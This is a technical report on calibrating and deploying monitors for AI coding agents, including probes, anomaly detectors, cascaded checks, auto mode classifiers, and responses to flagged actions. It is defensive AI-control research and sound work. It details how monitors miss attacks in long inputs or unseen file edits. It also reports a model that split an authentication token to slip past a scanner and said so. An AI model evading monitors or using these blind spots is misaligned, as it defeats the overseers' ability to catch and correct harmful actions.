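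The contrast between AUROC and detection is sharpest for the averaging probe, which averages activations over the whole request, whereas the main probe uses only the last token. Its AUROC of 0.922 comes from comparing single attempts by the agent. For the alarm test, Gao grouped ten attempts at each case and took the highest score among the harmless attempts, so a threshold had to be above nearly all of these maxima. At the 5% budget, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt obeyed the planted instruction. Using more attempts per case also sharply reduced the text-only monitor's detection at the 5% budget, from 36% with one attempt to 5% with ten.

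A strict budget widens the gap even when the unit stays the same. If scores for harmless and harmful cases both followed bell curves with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.957 would catch 78% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 25% at 0.1%. The invented firm needs a rate of 0.1%, but Gao did not test any rate below 5%.

Gao lists several limits. Two of the studies, on high-stakes messages and refusals, were retrospective because earlier results on those benchmarks were already known. The planted-instruction test had 38 harmful cases, short of its planned minimum of 40, and covered one attack and one small agent model. The four settings are not a random sample, so they can't show how often probes fail in practice. Gao also did not test whether acting on the alarms helps.

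### Three ways a threshold fails

A threshold can fail because there is too little calibration data, because the detector doesn't separate harmful cases from the strangest harmless ones, or because live traffic differs from the calibration set. These problems need different remedies, and a poor detection figure alone isn't enough to identify which one has occurred.

An operator can spot a shortage of calibration data before running any test. On the web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates, fewer than the 29 needed to certify even a 10% false-positive rate. Without a threshold, the monitor raises no alarms, and a dashboard that doesn't account for this would show a false-positive rate of zero. With a milder shortage, the threshold has to be set at the highest or second-highest calibration score, as with the high-stakes messages. The operator can collect more independent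 tasks, or accept a higher false-positive rate or lower confidence. Recording more actions from the same tasks doesn't help.

Testing on normal traffic can't show how well a detector separates harmful cases from normal ones. The false-positive rate can be as planned while the detector misses almost everything, so the firm also needs test cases that it knows are harmful, such as tasks from a copy of the model fine-tuned to misbehave. More calibration data won't solve this problem. Even with no safety margin, a 5% threshold in the refusal setting gave the probe a detection rate of only 75%.

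A better detector might help, and so might training the existing one for low false-positive rates instead of overall ranking. When Gao tried the second approach on refusals, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. In a version trained for the 5% budget, detection fell from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results by then, so the approach is worth testing further but isn't yet established.

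A mismatch between calibration and live traffic produces more false alarms than the certificate allows. For the planted instructions, the main probe's 10% threshold raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). This is unlikely to be bad luck, because the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.2% if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The firm has to recalibrate on recent tasks that include whatever has changed, because a larger sample of the old traffic would only give a more precise estimate of the old false-alarm rate.

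### After a model update

Updating a model changes the activations that the detector reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and tested the frozen probes after twelve kinds of update, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe task, update, layer and training sample. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, did little damage, with AUROC falling by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights caused a loss that large in 43% of cases, or 54% when the base model was also quantised. In about 14% of the fine-tuned cases, AUROC fell below 0.70.

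Probes for personal information degraded most. A monitor could also become much less useful without a large drop in AUROC. For probes that detected high-stakes prompts, the median AUROC fell by 0.014 across all updates, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

The information is usually still present in the updated model, but in a different direction. When Duan retrained probes on the new activations, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 stale probes in a targeted test of 216. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70, which may still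 be too low for a strict alarm.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes less sensitive to changes in the model. They describe each case by its angles to a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors, instead of by its raw activations. After refusal fine-tuning, ordinary probes lost about 5 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, while probes that used angles computed across several layers lost at most 4. Probes that used angles from a single layer did not reliably improve on ordinary probes, and on the larger model they were mostly worse. Rerunning the anchors through the updated model also gave mixed results.

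The two studies differ on how fragile ordinary probes are. Both used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. In Duan's tests, probes trained on it were the most stable of the four kinds, and at most 12% of the fine-tuned cases had a drop of 5 points or more. Bakker and Louizos modelled their experiment on Duan's but found average losses of about 5 points or more. The details of the fine-tuning evidently matter, so a firm can't assume that its own update will do little damage to its probes.

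Neither study tested an anomaly detector or reported how many false alarms an unchanged threshold would give after an update. AUROC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. If an update added 5 to every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold could flag a large part of the traffic.

An anomaly detector is in one way easier to refit than a probe, because it doesn't need labels. The firm can run the trusted set through the new model and recompute the averages and correlations. This assumes the new model still handles the trusted examples for normal reasons, so before refitting, the firm should score them with the old detector and have someone examine those whose scores changed most.

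Then it needs a new threshold. The firm could collect 2,995 tasks in about 22 minutes, but they would all come from one time of day. A sample spread over a week, with the new model running on a small share of traffic, would be more representative.

Each certificate also has a 5% chance of being wrong, and Gao notes that the guarantee doesn't cover repeated redeployments. If a firm recalibrates 20 times with independent calibration sets, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one threshold gives more false alarms than it should. Cutting δ for each certificate from 5% to 0.25% lowers that chance to 5%. This only about doubles the minimum sample for a 0.1% rate, from 2,995 to 5,989 tasks.

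### Watching the flag rate

Some changes are unannounced, so the firm should also track how many tasks the detector flags. An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for daily checks because a test with a 5% chance of a false warning, repeated every day for 30 days, has a 79% chance of giving at least one.

A running likelihood ratio avoids this. Suppose the firm wants to know if a customer group's flag rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.2%. It starts with *W* = 1, and after a day with *F* flags among *n* tasks it updates

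$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{old}}\times2^{F}\times\left(\frac{0.998}{0.999}\right)^{n-F}$$

Each flag doubles *W*, because a flag is twice as likely at the higher rate, and each unflagged task lowers it slightly. If the true rate is 0.1% or less, *W* doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. At a rate of 0.1%, a group with 2,000 tasks a day averages two flags a day. If the group starts getting four a day, *W* passes 20 on the fourth day.

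But after a month of normal traffic, *W* will be tiny and will take weeks to recover. The firm can reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method called CUSUM. Resetting *W* this way breaks the 1-in-20 guarantee, so the firm needs a higher limit. With a limit of 1,000, the average wait for a false warning would be at least 1,000 days, and the firm would still notice the doubling in nine days.

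Both versions assume that one flag doesn't make the next more likely. If a single batch job causes ten flags, the firm should count them as one, or *W* will rise a thousandfold. The extra flags behind a warning might come from a new library or from a model that has begun to misbehave, and the firm can only find out by auditing them. The firm should run a similar test for a falling flag rate, because an update that shrinks all the scores can make the detector miss nearly everything it should catch.

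### New tools, new customers and rates by group

A steady overall false-positive rate can hide a group for which the detector is useless. *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance* (Keevers, 2020) gives an example in which 97% of normal cases cluster around 0 and the other 3% around 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with a 5% overall rate may flag nearly every case in the small cluster because such cases are rare.

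Keevers proposes giving each group its own detector and threshold, and flagging a case only when every group's detector flags it. If each detector flags at most a share α of its own group, the combined system also flags at most α of that group, because it can't flag a case unless that group's detector does. This limit holds however much the mix of groups changes. The firm can add a detector for a new tool without retraining the others.

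Requiring every detector to flag a case also lowers the detection rate, because a harmful case escapes if any one detector classifies it as normal. In a test on handwritten digits, the detectors for 7s and 9s failed to flag 1s as abnormal. The coding firm usually knows which customer or tool a task involves, so it may be able to avoid some of this loss by using only the detector for that group.

Setting a separate threshold for each group takes a lot of calibration data. Certifying a 0.1% rate takes 2,995 harmless tasks per group, so 50 groups need about 150,000. A new group with 300 tasks can be certified only to a 1% rate. Until the group has more data, the firm can merge it with the most similar existing group and watch its flags closely.

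Error rates for small groups should be reported with the counts. On the planted instructions, both of the text-only monitor's false alarms at the 5% budget came from tasks that used the messaging program Slack. The false-positive rate on Slack tasks was 14% (2 of 14), compared with 3% overall, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. This result justifies collecting more Slack tasks, but it is too little evidence to set a threshold for them.

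### Adding cleared false alarms to the trusted set

When auditors clear 400 flags that a new library caused, adding those tasks to the trusted set can remove a large and permanent source of false alarms. It also keeps the detector up to date with what customers do.

How well adding cleared tasks to the trusted set works depends on the detector. With Mahalanobis distance, a few additions to a large trusted set barely change the scores. Suppose the library tasks lie 10 standard deviations from the average in one direction. If they make up 0.1% of the enlarged trusted set, their scores fall only to about 9.5. If they make up 5%, their scores fall to about 4, but the score of a task equally far away in the opposite direction also falls, from 10 to about 4.4, even though nobody has cleared anything like it.

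Local outlier factor confines the change to similar tasks, but it is more sensitive to mistakes. If the detector compares each case with its ten nearest neighbours, ten or so wrongly cleared copies of one fault can form a cluster, and later copies of the fault will then look normal.

Harmful tasks are also more common among cleared flags than in ordinary traffic. Suppose the detector flags 200 tasks a day, 8 of them harmful, and auditors clear 10% of the harmful ones. About 0.4% of the cleared tasks are then harmful, 40 times the base rate. An auditor who misses a fault once will probably miss the same kind of fault again, and these repeated errors would contaminate the trusted set much as the matching triggers did in the test by Keenan and colleagues.

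The firm should therefore add a task only when an auditor can explain why the detector flagged it, and preferably after a second person agrees. It should keep the old version of the trusted set so that it can undo the change if someone later finds a mistake. After each addition, it should rerun its known harmful cases, including some that use the new library. If their scores fall along with those of the harmless library tasks, the detector can no longer tell the two groups apart.

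Cleared false alarms don't belong in the calibration set, because they were selected for their high scores and are not a random sample of harmless work. After five days, the firm would have about 960 of them, all above the current threshold. If it added them, the 39th highest calibration score would be one of theirs, and the new threshold would be far too high. Changing the trusted set also changes every score, so the firm then has to recalibrate on a fresh random sample that shares no tasks with the trusted set.

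Setting a separate, higher threshold for tasks that use the new library is often safer than adding them to the trusted set. It removes most of the same false alarms without changing other tasks' scores, and a task that is unusual even for that library can still raise a flag.

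## Putting an automated second check before the human

A firm that can audit only 200 tasks a day can still set its detector's threshold low enough to flag thousands, if a second check, such as a text monitor, screens the flagged tasks first. People then see only the tasks that both stages flag. Since the second check handles a small share of the traffic, the firm can afford a good one.

### How the rates multiply

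Suppose the hypothetical coding firm lowers its threshold until the detector flags 5% of harmless tasks, or about 10,000 a day. If the second check escalates 2% of those, people receive about 200 false alarms a day, which is 0.1% of all harmless tasks.

The detection rates of the two checks also multiply. In an earlier example, a threshold this low caught 18 of the 20 harmful tasks, or 90%. If the second check escalates 80% of those, about 14 reach a person, for a combined detection rate of 72%. The single high threshold caught only 8 with nearly the same number of audits.

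$$f=f_1\times f_{2\mid 1}\qquad\qquad d=d_1\times d_{2\mid 1}$$

Here *f*₁ and *d*₁ are the detector's false-positive and detection rates. The other two factors are the second check's rates on tasks that the detector has already flagged, and these may differ a lot from its rates on ordinary tasks. Suppose a vendor reports that the second check flags 2% of all harmless tasks. If its errors have nothing to do with the detector's, the combined false-positive rate is 0.1%. If every harmless task that fools the second check also has a high anomaly score, the combined rate is 2%, or 4,000 false alarms a day. In general, if the two stages' false alarms have a correlation of *r*,

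$$f=f_1f_2+r\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

With *r* = 0.1, *f* is about 0.4%, so even this weak overlap quadruples the false alarms to about 800 a day. Code in an obscure programming language could easily cause such an overlap, because it is far from the trusted set and a language model may also misread it.

Overlap in misses helps, though, because a harmful task reaches a person only if both stages flag it. Suppose the detector alone would catch 90% of all harmful tasks and the second check alone would catch 80%. Together they catch 80% if the second check would also miss every task the detector misses, but only 70% if they have no misses in common. The best second check would therefore miss the same harmful tasks as the detector and raise false alarms on different harmless ones.

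The firm can estimate *r* by running both stages on its calibration set. Of 50,000 harmless tasks, about 2,500 will reach the second check, and about 50 will get through it if the 2% figure is right. If no more than 38 get through, the firm can be 95% confident that the combined rate is below 0.1%, as long as it didn't use the same tasks to tune either stage.

The second check runs on one task in twenty, so it costs about 95% less than running it on every task. Functional attribution could serve as this check, but it would need about 30 H100s to keep up with 10,000 tasks a day.

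### Probes as the first stage

Most of the evidence on using a model's internals this way comes from probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. They tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them real text, each with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases.

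The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models, and used roughly a millionth of the computing. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms affect users directly. A first filter can tolerate a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, because a false alarm uses only a little more computing, and the probes catch far more high-stakes cases at those rates.

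Their cascade scores every case with the probe, sends those nearest the median score to a language model, and averages the two scores. Adding a one-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe still improved the results, so the two were probably making different errors. With the probe, a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model did as well judging only 40% of cases as it did judging all of them alone. The probe did not make the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, more accurate, but the cascade came close to that monitor's accuracy with a fraction of the compute.

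The coding firm shouldn't copy the rule for choosing cases. Looking for doubtful cases near the median score makes sense when half of the test set is high-stakes. But when one task in 10,000 is harmful, the median task is ordinary, so the rule would send routine work to the second check and skip the tasks with the highest scores.

A language model should easily correct some of the probe's mistakes. For example, the probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Harmful requests that the probe fails to flag would never reach this second check. One harmful request scored lower when it followed a harmless one about planning a trip to Barcelona.

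### Long inputs

Google DeepMind ran into a much worse form of this dilution. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on requests surrounded by whole code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

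| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| MultiMax probe, using the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe with a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
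| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages its score over every token. An attack that takes up 200 of 900,000 tokens gets 0.02% of the weight in that average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh the few that matter. Using the highest token score instead fixes the misses, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each extra action in a task does. One variant of the MultiMax probe flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

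The rolling-window probe is a compromise that averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. Training on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

An anomaly detector that averages activations over a whole task would probably have the same weakness. The coding firm should score short stretches of each task and use the highest score, then calibrate on tasks of the same length as its customers'. It should also plant test faults at the beginning, middle and end of long tasks.

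DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. It accepts inputs that score below the lower one as harmless, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends only the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the rolling-window probe or Flash alone, and sending many more made the error rise again. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but the cascade clearly used less compute, about a fiftieth of what running Flash on every input would take. These findings informed the probes Google has deployed on Gemini.

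The rolling-window probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Flash missed. If such an attack scores below the lower threshold, it never reaches Flash.

### Anthropic's probe-first classifiers

Anthropic has published flag rates on real traffic for a system of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give forbidden help, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

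During December 2025, the researchers ran the system in a shadow deployment, scoring production traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. It would therefore have refused about 1% of what the probe escalated, close to the proportions in the firm's example.

The 0.05% isn't exactly a false-positive rate, because some of those requests may have been real attacks. The traffic test also doesn't show how many attacks got through. To assess that, Anthropic relied on people who tried to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious weakness, but no method that got the system to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

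A probe's low compute use is especially valuable in the first check, which runs on all traffic. In an earlier version of the system, a small language model did this check and sent about 10% of traffic on to the next one. The first check used about 77% of the system's compute. Replacing the language model with a probe cut the system's total compute roughly eightfold. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1%.

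Cunningham and colleagues also looked at whether the stages make the same errors. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's rankings agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a text classifier also blocked more attacks than combining two text classifiers. These results are encouraging, but they did not measure whether the stages share false alarms, which a firm with few auditors needs to know.

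The text classifier can't simply overrule the probe in this system. For escalated cases, the final score is

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is 1.3, which still leans towards harm. Letting the classifier decide alone would discard the probe's strong evidence.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a widely used two-stage check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces it as the standard setting on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Both stages read text, so auto mode provides evidence about two-stage checking but not about internal detectors.

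Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules immediately allow some actions, including reading files and editing files inside the project. Most others, such as shell commands, go to a language model that is instructed to err towards blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the same model gets the same text again and reasons before answering. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the model into approving an action, and the results of commands, which may contain planted instructions.

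| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Missed, 52 real overreaching actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the overreaching actions that the first had caught. The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's own employees. With only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

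The 0.4% is also a rate per action. If the coding firm's monitor had the same rate, between 800 and 8,000 harmless tasks a day would contain a false alarm, far more than its staff could audit. The rate is workable in auto mode because a blocked action goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently and got very different figures. They wrote 128 requests for four jobs: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting build artifacts. The user's aim was always clear, but the requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

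Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the underlying counts, including a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. Together with the rates that Ji and colleagues report for the 160 actions the classifier judged, they imply this breakdown:

| | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Authorised actions | Blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits the classifier never saw | 51 | 51 | 42 | 0 |
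| Actions the classifier judged | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Nearly half of the misses were file edits inside the project, which the rules let through. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. An internal detector could score these edits too, since the model produces activations for every action and a simple score takes very little compute.

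The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did judge, mainly, it seems, because the requests were deliberately ambiguous, with authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Anthropic's 52 actions include only overreach that somebody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The same difference explains the false alarms, because many of the test's authorised actions were close to the boundary, whereas most everyday commands are nowhere near it. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap to the different workload and see no contradiction.

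Anthropic's own analysis points to the same weakness. In most of the misses examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. More reasoning about the same text doesn't reliably fix this, because the text may not make clear what the user wanted.

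An operator's own miss rate will depend on how many of its AI's harmful actions are ambiguous. If a quarter of those actions resembled the ones in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the miss rate would be about 33%.

### When the first stage is an anomaly detector

The compute savings should carry over to an anomaly detector, but the detection rates may not. If a second check passed on 80% of the harmful cases that the detectors caught at a 5% false-positive rate in Chen and colleagues' tests, people would see 33% to 51% of all harmful cases with Mahalanobis distance and 72% to 77% with a supervised probe.

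Anomaly detectors also need different rules for combining scores. DeepMind's cascade treats the probe's highest scores as attacks without consulting a language model, which is reasonable because the probe was trained on attacks. The highest anomaly score of the day may come from harmless but unfamiliar work, so it still needs a second check. Anthropic's weighted average works because both of its numbers estimate harm. A Mahalanobis distance doesn't estimate harm, so a firm would need labelled cases to convert it before averaging it with a text monitor's score.

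A text monitor should be good at clearing false alarms caused by unfamiliar libraries, because a language model whose training covered the library can recognize that the agent is using it normally.

The same monitor would probably also clear a task in which only the internals looked odd, just as the pictures alone cannot reveal tampering in Christiano's vault. If the second check cannot distinguish a harmful task from harmless work, it will escalate both at the same rate. Suppose this is true of 6 of the 18 harmful tasks that the firm's detector flags each day. At an escalation rate of 2%, a person would see one of them about every eight days. The second check would discard the rest, even though catching such tasks is the best reason to have an anomaly detector.

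Nobody knows how common such cases are. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states are detectable only from activations. A real second check has far less information and computing power than the ideal reader in Gao's argument. Auto mode's classifier, for example, doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on commands when the decisive fact is missing from the text. For example, a command that clears old build files and recompiles a program deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because that project defines "clean" differently in one of its files. The paper pairs 102 dangerous tasks, in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, with safe versions that have the same request and command but a harmless tool. Monitors that relied on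 text blocked both the dangerous commands and the safe ones.

The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed container, records what it does to files and the network, and gives a language model a short report. If the model flags a problem, the system restores the earlier state. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems, and it blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. A coding firm could use the same method as its second check. It would catch the deletion of a file that the command text didn't mention, but not an agent deliberately writing a weak test, because the effects would look like ordinary work.

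### Testing what the second check throws away

Safe twins are also a good way to test the whole pipeline. The firm could fine-tune a copy of its model to misbehave on a trigger and prepare three groups of harmful tasks: those with obvious harm in the text, those with harm only an expert would notice, and those with harm that leaves no sign in the text the second check receives. Each task needs a safe twin that is as similar as possible. For each group, the firm should count how many harmful tasks the detector flags, how many of those the second check escalates, and how many flagged safe twins it escalates. If the second check escalates flagged harmful tasks and flagged safe twins at the same rate, it does no better than a random draw for that group.

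The trigger itself might be causing the flags, as the names in the prompts may have done in the quirky models. To find out, the firm can fit a detector to a copy of the model that doesn't have the fault, then run the same prompts through that copy. If the prompts still cause flags, the detector is probably reacting to unusual text.

The firm should also compare three ways of choosing 200 tasks to audit: the detector alone, the text monitor alone on all traffic, and the two in sequence. If the text monitor alone finds everything the sequence finds, the detector saves compute but adds no information. If the detector alone finds harmful tasks that the sequence misses, the second check is discarding useful flags.

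Auditing live traffic is a much slower test. In the worked example, the second check clears about 9,800 flagged tasks a day, of which 3 or 4 are harmful. Harmful tasks are about 35 times as common among these cleared tasks as among tasks the detector never flagged, but 20 random audits a day would still find only one about every 136 days. The firm would probably do better to use those 20 audits on the cleared tasks with the highest anomaly scores, taking one from each group of similar tasks.

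## Deciding what happens to a flagged action: block, resample or escalate

A second check takes a few seconds, and a human audit takes about 24 minutes once somebody starts it. Meanwhile, the system has to block the coding agent's proposed command, resample it (draw another from the model), escalate it, hand the request to a model that the firm trusts more, or let it run and audit it later.

| Response | If the action is harmful | If the flag is false | Time taken | Evidence left |
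|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | It doesn't run, but the agent may try another way | The agent loses a step or the whole task | Almost none | The command, but not what it would have done |
| Resample | Another draw replaces it, and that draw may also be harmful | A little extra computing | Seconds per draw | None, unless the system logs discarded draws |
| Escalate | It doesn't run if the reviewer recognises the harm | Harmless work waits | Seconds for a second check, minutes to hours for a person | The command and a verdict |
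| Hand to a more trusted model | That model's action replaces it | The user may get weaker work | One more generation | Both models' outputs, if the system keeps them |
| Run now, audit later | The harm happens | Only the cost of the audit | None | The command and its effects |

Anthropic and OpenAI have described how they use most of the responses above. They flag actions with text monitors and trained classifiers, not anomaly detectors, so their experience is a better guide to how agents and users react to these responses than to how often an anomaly flag would be right.

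### What the agent does after a block

Blocking an action often disrupts an agent's work less than it seems to, because the agent can look for another route. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a text monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

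Seven denials are too few to support a strong conclusion, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials in the internal deployment. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial at Gusto, a software company that uses Claude Code. The company takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful, although the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct.

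Telling the agent why the system blocked its command probably helps. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that Codex gets the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. Codex may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask. An anomaly detector can't supply reasons like these. Most Claude Code sessions show only the words "Blocked by classifier", according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. Neither company has published a comparison of agents that did and didn't get a reason.

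A blocked agent may look for another route to the same harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for hours or days and that once tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner stopped the attempt after detecting an authentication token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. The model stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A detector that scores each step separately might not have flagged any of them.

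OpenAI later tested how a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, reacts to a block. Each test began just after a denial, and the model failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak configuration to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer. OpenAI was testing its own model, but any firm could run the same test on its agent before relying on blocks. After blocking an action, the firm could also use a lower threshold for the rest of that task.

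Users also need an easy way to recover from false blocks. Claude Code lists recent denials so that the user can mark one for a retry. In Codex, the user can approve one exact action for one retry, and the reviewer then checks it again, taking the approval into account. Such a narrow exception is safer than raising the threshold for everyone in response to one complaint.

### Holding the action, or letting it run

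Escalation keeps the action available while someone decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who can continue the work if the alarm was false. The user is a convenient reviewer because they know what the agent was supposed to do and don't have other people's tasks to review. But the user also wants the job finished, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If the flag suggests that the user is doing harm, someone else has to review it.

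Sometimes no user is available to review a flagged action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that misalignment monitoring covers all external use of Astra that involves tools. When this monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action, but a task running through the API, the interface for other companies' programs, stops. The same flag can therefore lead to an escalation in one product and a block in another. The invented firm should also expect users to be unavailable at times, since many of its customers run the agent overnight.

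Escalating to an automated check is much faster. OpenAI holds some responses to cybersecurity and biology requests while an extra check runs, then continues the response or tells the user it can't show the content. A monitor that reads activations can act even earlier. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, activation classifiers trained on sensitive subjects can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

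For most ordinary work, the firm can let a flagged action run and audit it later. The auditor can then see the command, its results and what the agent did with them, which is often the easiest way to tell whether an odd-looking command was harmless. This works only when somebody can undo the damage. The firm can make more actions reversible, and so hold fewer of them, by saving a copy of each file before the agent changes it.

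A warning is another mild response. In Claude Code's auto mode, a probe checks web pages, files and tool results for text that may be an attempt to hijack the agent. If the probe finds any, Anthropic's system adds a warning to what the agent reads and lets the work continue. A warning makes sense when the danger comes from outside, because the agent can take it into account, but less so if the agent itself is misbehaving.

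### What resampling changes

Resampling is attractive because the work continues and nobody has to wait. Suppose that at a certain point in a task the model would act harmfully in one draw in five. The detector flags 70% of harmful draws and 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 tasks reach such a point, the first draws divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful draws (200) | 140 | 60 |
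| Harmless draws (800) | 8 | 792 |

With no monitor, 200 harmful actions would run. If the system blocks every flagged draw, 60 run, which is 6% of the total, but 148 actions (14.8%) don't happen at all. If the system redraws until the detector raises no flag, all 1,000 tasks continue, and the share of harmful actions is 60 out of 852, or about 7%. For a model that acts harmfully in a share *q* of draws, with detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the share after resampling is

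$$h=\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)(1-f)}$$

Compared with blocking, resampling lets about 138 more harmless actions and about 10 more harmful ones run. It is the better choice if one harmful action does less damage than 13 harmless ones do good. That is true when the harm is untidy code, but far from true when it is stolen passwords. Resampling adds little computation, because the system averages about 1.17 draws per action.

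Nearly all the benefit comes from the first redraw. If the system redraws a flagged action once and blocks the replacement if it is also flagged, 6.9% of the actions the tasks call for are harmful and run. Only 2.2% are blocked, so further redraws would recover little work.

The result depends heavily on how often the model would act harmfully:

| Harmful draws | Blocking: harmful actions that run | Blocking: work stopped | Resampling: harmful actions that run |
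|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 6% | 14.8% | 7% |
| 50% | 15% | 35.5% | 23% |
| 90% | 27% | 63.1% | 73% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% | 100% |

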